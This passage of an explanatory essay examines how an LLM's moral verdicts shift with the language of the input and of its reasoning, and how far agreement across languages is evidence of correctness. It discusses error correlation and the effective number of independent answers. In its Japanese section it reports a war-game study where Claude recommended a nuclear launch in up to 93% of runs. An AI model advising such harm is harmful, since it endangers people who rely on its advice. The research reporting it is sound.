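The two measures differ because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose a model judges 40 of 100 narrators harshly, and translating the stories and changing the reasoning language each flip 18 verdicts. If translating the stories flips 9 verdicts each way, the harsh rate stays at 40%. If changing the reasoning language turns 13 harsh verdicts lenient and 5 lenient verdicts harsh, the rate falls to 32%.

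The real data on reasoning language look much like the second case. Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of AITA runs that differed only in the reasoning language. The verdict flipped from harsh to lenient in 1,710 pairs and from lenient to harsh in 808, for a total of 2,518 flips. The net shift toward leniency was 902 pairs, or 6.9 percentage points.

A consistent shift toward leniency when the model reasons in Chinese suggests that it has a higher threshold for condemning an act in that language. Flips in both directions look more like differences in how the model interprets the story, or like chance. The input language therefore matters a lot to someone who wants a verdict on one dilemma, even though it hardly changes how severe a model's verdicts are overall.

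Some of the flips would probably have happened without any change of language. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 English posts from the same Reddit forum. Repeated runs on an unchanged post gave different verdicts 4 to 13% of the time, depending on the model. Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the post from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Their models chose among five verdicts with some random sampling, so these rates may be higher than they would be in Li and colleagues' experiment, which had two verdicts and no deliberate randomness. But Li and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they have no baseline of their own.

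Borderline cases probably account for many of the flips. Changing the input language and changing the reasoning language flipped verdicts on the same stories more often than would be expected if the two effects were independent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that verdicts flipped most on posts where a model's verdicts already varied between runs. When almost any change can flip a verdict, a flip in Chinese is weak evidence that the model holds a different moral view in that language.

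### Calibration drift

Li and colleagues describe the shift toward leniency as calibration drift, meaning that a model changes how severely it judges but keeps the same moral priorities. To measure priorities, they had five language models score each story on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. A score of +2 meant that the principle mainly guided the narrator, and −2 that the narrator acted against it. They split authority into family and society, because the AITA conflicts are mostly about families and the CMoral ones mostly about institutions. For each model and pair of languages, they then fitted the equation

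ln( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + β₁ · care + β₂ · equality + … + β₇ · purity

where P is the probability of a harsh verdict. The intercept β₀ is the model's baseline severity, and the other coefficients show how strongly its verdicts depend on each principle.

When Ernie had to reason in Chinese instead of English about the English AITA stories, β₀ fell from +0.218 to −0.729, while the coefficient for care barely moved, from −0.759 to −0.753. For a story that scores 0 on every principle, the probability of a harsh verdict therefore drops from 55% to 33%. Being guided by care still lowers a narrator's odds of a harsh verdict by almost the same factor as before.

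Across the models, the rankings of the seven coefficients had a mean correlation of 0.88 between language conditions, and none fell below 0.82. Correlations this high still allow some reordering. If three pairs of neighbouring priorities swapped places, the correlation would be 0.89. A swap between two minor principles also counts the same as one between two important ones, even though the coefficients can differ greatly in size. Ernie's coefficient for care, for example, was far larger than those for purity or family authority.

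A separate study supports stable rankings without relying on scores for moral principles. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) asked eight newer models about up to 105 moral stories in six languages and compared how each model's verdicts varied from story to story. The correlation between one model's verdicts in two languages averaged 0.88, against 0.81 for two different models in the same language. Much of this agreement comes from the models distinguishing serious violations from acceptable acts. For contested stories alone, the correlation between one model's verdicts across languages was 0.70. The study varied the language of the question, so it does not test the effect of the reasoning language.

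Priorities that stay stable while severity shifts with the reasoning language would also fit the finding by Farid and colleagues that verdicts differ between languages more than the stated reasoning does. This pattern could come from a single "judge" step shared by all languages, with a threshold for condemnation that depends on the reasoning language. But separate routes for each language would produce the same correlations if they had learned similar priorities, because the equation describes which stories a model condemns and not how it reaches the verdict.

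Li and colleagues interpret their results inconsistently. They write in their discussion that models do not adopt a different moral framework in Chinese, but in their conclusion they write that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks". They base the second claim on three cases. In one, a couple ask the relatives staying with them to stop showering together. According to the English explanation, the hosts are at fault for restricting guests who are under great stress about a sick child. According to the Chinese one, hosts may set basic rules, and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture.

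These cases are weak evidence for a general change of framework. The researchers selected them because the verdict had flipped and the moral scores had changed a lot. They also compared only the all-English and all-Chinese versions, so the difference could come from the language of the story. The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so a model that has already excused the hosts will naturally mention reasons in their favour. The models' priorities could still be stable on average, even if a few stories bring out quite different considerations.

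### What else the instruction changed

The researchers set the reasoning language by telling the model that it was a native English or Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in that language, and that all its reasoning and output must be in that language. A model might therefore judge differently because it is playing a Chinese person rather than because it is reasoning in Chinese.

Ernie's results on CMoral suggest that telling a model which language to reason in can change its verdicts even if the model doesn't comply. According to the compliance figures, Ernie never reasoned in English about the Chinese stories, even when told to. Yet it gave harsh verdicts on 43.6% of them when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the reasoning language cannot explain the 12-point difference.

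When instructed to reason in English about Chinese stories, six of the nine models complied at least 94% of the time, DeepSeek and Grok about three quarters of the time, and Ernie 37% of the time on AITA. Among the six compliant models, the effect of the reasoning language was 5.17 points and that of the input language was 3.54, a ratio of 1.46. Among the other three, the ratio was 3.42. The compliant models give the fairer estimate because their reasoning language usually changed as intended.

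Li and colleagues also tested the persona explanation with 30 stories and three models. They compared the models' verdicts under an ordinary English prompt and two Chinese prompts. One Chinese prompt used the persona, and the other told the model to answer in Chinese but apply the same ethical principles as in English.

| Model | Flips from English, with the Chinese persona | Flips from English, with English principles |
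|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The second instruction reduced the flips but did not remove them, so the persona is probably only part of the cause. The samples of about 30 stories are too small to say much more, since the change for Qwen and for Claude is one verdict each.

Another possible cause is that models deliberated less in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations. But the researchers measured length in characters, and Chinese needs far fewer characters to express the same content. The diary question takes 56 characters in English and 15 in Chinese, a ratio of 0.27, close to the 0.25 measured for the reasoning. The Chinese reasoning may therefore have contained nearly as much as the English.

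The answer format could also produce apparent leniency, since "N" always meant that the narrator had done nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues asked their questions in opposite wordings, such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?". Every combination of model and language leaned toward "no". On average, models were about 22 points less likely to endorse a judgment when the question named it than when it named the opposite. The strength of this tendency depended largely on the combination of model and language. If a model leans more toward "no" when it reasons in Chinese, it will seem more lenient without judging the acts any differently. Li and colleagues did not ask the reversed question, which would have revealed such a tendency.

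### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

If the content of the reasoning causes the verdict flips, flips should be rare when a model writes much the same thing in both languages. Li and colleagues checked this in the 13,017 pairs of AITA runs. They converted the reasoning and the explanation into vectors that represent meaning across languages, then measured how similar the versions in the two languages were.

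| Pairs of runs | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 19.34% |
| Most similar quarter by reasoning | 14.47% |
| Most similar by both reasoning and explanation | 2.93% |

The fall to 2.93% is not strong evidence that the reasoning drives the verdict, because most of it appears only after selecting pairs with similar explanations. Models write the explanation after the verdict, to justify it. Explanations that defend opposite verdicts usually differ, so choosing pairs with similar explanations mostly means choosing pairs with the same verdict.

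The fall from 19.34% to 14.47% is more informative because the reasoning comes before the verdict. It suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, though less than the larger drop implies. The figure may still overstate how much the content matters, since reasoning often ends by stating the verdict. It could also understate this, since one similarity score for a long text can miss the sentence that decides the verdict, such as a remark that the girlfriend has known the son for only six months.

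The researchers interpret the remaining flips as a sign that the output language also affects the verdict when the model writes its answer. Chance or the persona could also explain the flips. A better test would be to insert a translation of the English reasoning into the Chinese run, much like the swap suggested earlier for Hindi.

Written reasoning may also have little effect on how models answer some value questions. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values based on short scenarios, found that models made the same choice with and without reasoning in 90 to 97% of cases.

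### Japanese and other languages

Li and colleagues studied only English and Chinese, so they could not tell whether Chinese in particular makes models lenient or whether any language other than English would. They mention a parallel with bilingual people, who in some studies judge more leniently in a foreign language. Ernie, a Chinese model, fits that parallel poorly because it became much more lenient in Chinese.

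Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on everyday dilemmas in another language. The closest match is by Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, which crosses English and Japanese in a fictional war game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a nuclear-armed country that was already certain to win against an opponent unable to retaliate. It chose a nuclear launch in the following share of 30 runs per condition:

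| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

By Li and colleagues' formulas, the reasoning language again has a larger effect than the input language, 64.5 points compared with 21.5. But reasoning in Japanese made Claude less willing to do harm, while reasoning in Chinese made most models more willing to excuse it. These results don't fit a general tendency to be more lenient outside English.

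The instruction itself also affects the result. With the English prompt, Claude launched in 40% of runs when given no instruction about reasoning and in 93% when told to reason in English. That change is almost as large as the one from switching the reasoning to Japanese. Claude also had to give its action before its visible reasoning, so the visible Japanese text cannot have caused the decision. The cause could be hidden reasoning or the instruction alone. The study used this design with only one model and one scenario. In a broader comparison of prompt languages, four of the nine models launched almost every time in every language, which left little room for language to have an effect.

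In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) cover more languages but measure accuracy instead of severity. They gave Qwen3-4B moral dilemmas in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, and asked what a character with particular values would decide. Forcing the model to reason in the language of the question lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. After training on its own correct reasoning in all six languages, it scored higher than the original model and reasoned mostly in the language of the question. Some changes of verdict under a forced reasoning language may therefore be mistakes that training can reduce, rather than differences in values.

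Many models reason in English by default, so matching verdicts on the diary in Hindi and Chinese would not show whether a model would be equally severe if it reasoned in those languages.

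## How much agreement proves when errors are shared

Matching verdicts in five languages are strong evidence only if the model's mistakes in one language are largely independent of its mistakes in the others. Error correlation measures how strongly the mistakes are linked. It is 0 if a wrong answer in Hindi makes a wrong answer in Chinese no more likely, and 1 if the model is always right in both or wrong in both. A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent answers. The formula is easy to apply to factual questions but hard to apply to the diary question, because nobody can look up the right verdict.

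### The effective number of answers

Suppose a model answers questions in *n* languages and is right with probability *p* in each. Score every answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the average score:

1. A single score has variance p(1 − p).
2. Two scores with correlation *r* have covariance r · p(1 − p).
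3. The average of *n* scores combines *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Its variance is therefore p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.
4. The average of *m* independent scores has variance p(1 − p) / m.

Setting the last two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five languages count as five independent answers if r = 0, as 5/3 (about 1.7) if r = 0.5, and as one if r = 1. Adding more languages soon adds little, because *m* can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, even a hundred languages count as fewer than two independent answers.

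Researchers have mostly applied the formula to panels of different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two replies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of AI judges to check labels for online shopping.

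| Panel | Answers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| SynthAVE: 21 configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number describes how stable an average is. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that for raw errors the number is exact only when their variances are equal, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote is right. Finding out how far to trust a unanimous answer requires calculating the probabilities directly.

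### Five languages, one answer

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 70% of the time in each of five languages. On one question, it gives the same answer in all five. If its errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. The probability that the unanimous answer is right is therefore

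0.168 / (0.168 + 0.0024) = 0.986

Now suppose that a core shared by all the languages, as under English-like or language-neutral judgment, settles all five answers in 80% of cases. The core is also right 70% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the model answers independently in each language. Then

all right: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.168 = 0.594

all wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.0024 = 0.240

and the unanimous answer is right with probability 0.594 / (0.594 + 0.240), or about 71%. Asking in four more languages has raised confidence by one percentage point. When the core settles the question, the answers always match, but independent answers all match only 17% of the time. About 96% of unanimous answers therefore come from the core. The error correlation in this example is 0.8, so the five answers have an effective number of 1.2.

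The example treats every question as equally hard. Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes unanimity more informative, because the questions that get unanimous answers tend to be the easy ones. Kohli's nine models were right about 68% of the time on average, but when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

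### Measuring shared errors

Accurate models agree often even if they share no weaknesses, simply because they are both usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove this effect with the formula

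κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Their version, called CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it can use the probability that a model gives to each option. For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, they would choose the same option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. If they actually do so 85% of the time, κ is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.57. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

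In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for which companies had made the models. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because models may favour certain option letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead creates a baseline by shuffling each model's own wrong answers among the questions.

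The overlap was also large in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some shared errors may have come from the questions. The hardest ones included two about a resolution that the models had not been given, one about a ruling from after their training, and one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

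A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this is not evidence that the group collectively "knows" the answers, which is how Manrique and colleagues interpret it. Fifteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Kim and colleagues' method would not work for verdicts of "wrong" or "permissible", because two incorrect answers to a two-option question are always the same. Researchers would have to measure how often errors occur on the same questions, as κ does.

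### One model in several languages

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used CAPA to compare each model's answers across 20 languages, testing eight models with up to 14 billion parameters on 13,844 multiple-choice questions. A model's answers in two languages were generally more alike than two models' answers in the same language. Changing the language therefore seems to add less independent evidence than changing the model. If a model's errors in five languages had a correlation of 0.56, the same as the correlation between the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok, its five answers would count as about 1.5 independent answers.

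The similarity across languages rose with model size and accuracy. It was lower in subjects such as philosophy and sociology than in mathematics and physics, so an estimate based on factual or technical questions may not apply to moral ones.

A model can also repeat a detailed mistake in a second language. *FirmCORe* (2026) tests reasoning about how companies might work together, and each answer has four parts. Gemma3-12B gave exactly the same wrong answer in both languages for 38.8% of the questions, and two different wrong answers for another 43.3%. For three newer Qwen models, the share of identical wrong answers ranged from 21.5% to 26.2%.

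Languages do add some variety. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of getting several answers to a science question: running the English version repeatedly, paraphrasing it in English, and translating it. The table shows the averages for four answers, using human translations:

| Model | At least one right: repeats | Paraphrases | Languages | Majority vote right: repeats | Paraphrases | Languages |
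|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3% | 71.1% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |

Four answers in different languages were 1 to 4 percentage points more likely to include a right one than four repeats. With 17 answers, the advantage was about 8 points. But majority votes across languages were less accurate than votes across repeats in all three models. Voting accuracy fell as the number of languages grew, because the right answer often appeared in only a few of them.

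More varied answers raise the chance that at least one is right, even when the variety comes from errors. Four random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 68% of the time, more often than the repeated runs of Qwen or Llama did. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) used the same kind of measure on a common-sense test and found that the score kept rising with more languages but levelled off early with repeated runs. Both studies show that using more languages varies a model's answers more than repeating the question does, but neither shows that the added answers are usually correct.

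Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, sampled 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each school mathematics problem in each language. The answers were more consistent within a language than across languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) made the same comparison with agents that use software tools. Taking a majority vote over five runs mainly removed random variation, raising agreement by 0.07 to 0.08 within a language and by about 0.05 between languages.

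Elhady and colleagues then trained models to match the combined answers from all the languages, without telling them which answers were correct. Average accuracy rose by 7.8 to 21.7 points, depending on the model's size. Agreement can be evidence that an answer is correct, at least in mathematics, where wrong answers can be spread over many numbers. But the gain does not seem to depend on pooling independent evidence from many languages. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to match only its English answers raised accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 15.4 for all the languages combined. Much of the benefit probably came from making the model's answers in its weaker languages match its English ones.

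Training can also increase agreement much more than accuracy. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used direct consistency optimisation, which makes a model rank answers alike in every language. It raised Gemma3-12B's consistency by 10.2 points, but its accuracy by only 1.2 points in English and 2.9 in other languages. Matching verdicts from a model trained this way are weaker evidence, because its developers rewarded agreement itself.

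### The missing answer key

Every measure of error correlation above depends on knowing which answers are wrong. Without that knowledge, a shared mistake looks exactly like a shared correct answer. Two imaginary models show the problem. Both judge the same large set of acts, half of which really are wrong:

- The first model recognises which acts are wrong, but makes independent mistakes on 10% of them in each language.
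- The second model condemns anything done in secret, which is true of half the acts but has no connection with whether they are wrong. In each language, it independently departs from this rule 10% of the time.

For both models, the verdicts in any two languages match 82% of the time. But when the verdicts match, the first model is right 99% of the time and the second only 50%. No statistic based only on how often the verdicts match can tell the models apart, even with more languages, because the pattern of matches and mismatches is the same for both.

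Researchers can't measure how correlated a model's errors are by correlating its verdicts, because the truth influences every verdict and so accurate verdicts correlate too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes this mistake in repeated judgments of whether a response was correct. Two reasoning models seemed to have unusually correlated judgments, but the difference disappeared when the researchers analysed correct and incorrect responses separately. There is no agreed way to make that separation for disputed moral questions.

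### Substitutes for an answer key

Researchers could start with acts that almost everyone condemns or accepts in every language community they study. Kohli similarly used the majority label from 100 people as the answer key for a non-moral task. But capable models seldom make mistakes on such easy moral cases. A model that is right on 98% of 500 items makes only ten errors per language. If the errors were independent, two languages would share 0.2 of them on average, so even three or four shared errors would stand out.

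But the result might not carry over to harder questions. A model could judge familiar acts the same way in every language but evaluate disputed ones separately in each. Human consensus can also be mistaken, and a model that learned the mistake from human writing would pass the test in every language.

A second approach is to plant a bias. Researchers could train a model, using only Hindi text, to judge that reading other people's letters is acceptable, and then test it in English and Chinese. They would know which verdicts they had changed, so they could count how many of those changes appear in the other languages. Zhou and colleagues did a version of this using wrong moral labels. How far the errors spread depended on the language and the test, so one such test cannot establish how much a model shares across languages. A bias from brief further training may also spread differently from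 one learned from the original training text.

Planted errors can also show when an average correlation is misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Similarly, a bias shared by three of five languages could determine the majority judgment. Researchers should therefore report the correlation for each pair of languages as well as the average.

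Researchers could test a model for contradictions without knowing which moral judgments are correct. They could count how often it calls the same act both wrong and permissible, and check whether it does so on the same dilemmas in different languages. This would reveal shared confusion and habits such as always saying "yes", but not a bias that the model applies consistently.

### When disagreement is more informative

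If each question has one right answer and is translated faithfully, disagreements between languages set a minimum for a model's error rate. With two options, each disagreement contains exactly one error, so if the verdicts in two languages differ on a share *d* of the questions, the average error rate across the two languages is at least *d*/2. Farid and colleagues found that verdicts in English and Spanish differed on 18% of items. On those assumptions, the models were wrong at least 9% of the time on average. Perfect agreement would put no limit on the error rate, because both verdicts could be wrong.

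A split can also reveal that the shared core did not settle the answer. In the five-language example, the answers can split four to one only when the model judges independently in each language. The majority is then right with probability

(0.7⁴ × 0.3) / (0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.3⁴ × 0.7) = 0.927

A four-to-one majority is therefore right 93% of the time, while a unanimous answer is right only 71% of the time. This reversal depends on all questions being equally hard. It may not occur in practice, because unanimous answers are often answers to easy questions.

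Comparing majority verdicts over repeated runs shows whether a disagreement is more than random variation. If the Hindi and English majorities still differ on the diary after 50 runs each, the cause is probably systematic, such as a misreading, a different evaluation or the language in which the model reasons.

The disagreement alone does not show which verdict is mistaken. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) examined a model that accepts or rejects answers to knowledge questions. When its judgments in other languages differed from its English ones, most of the differences were new errors rather than corrections. This is a reason to trust the English answer on facts, but a weaker reason to trust the English verdict on the diary, because that verdict may reflect assumptions common among English speakers. A person who sees both verdicts can compare the model's reasons and check whether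 "without permission" means the same thing in both versions.
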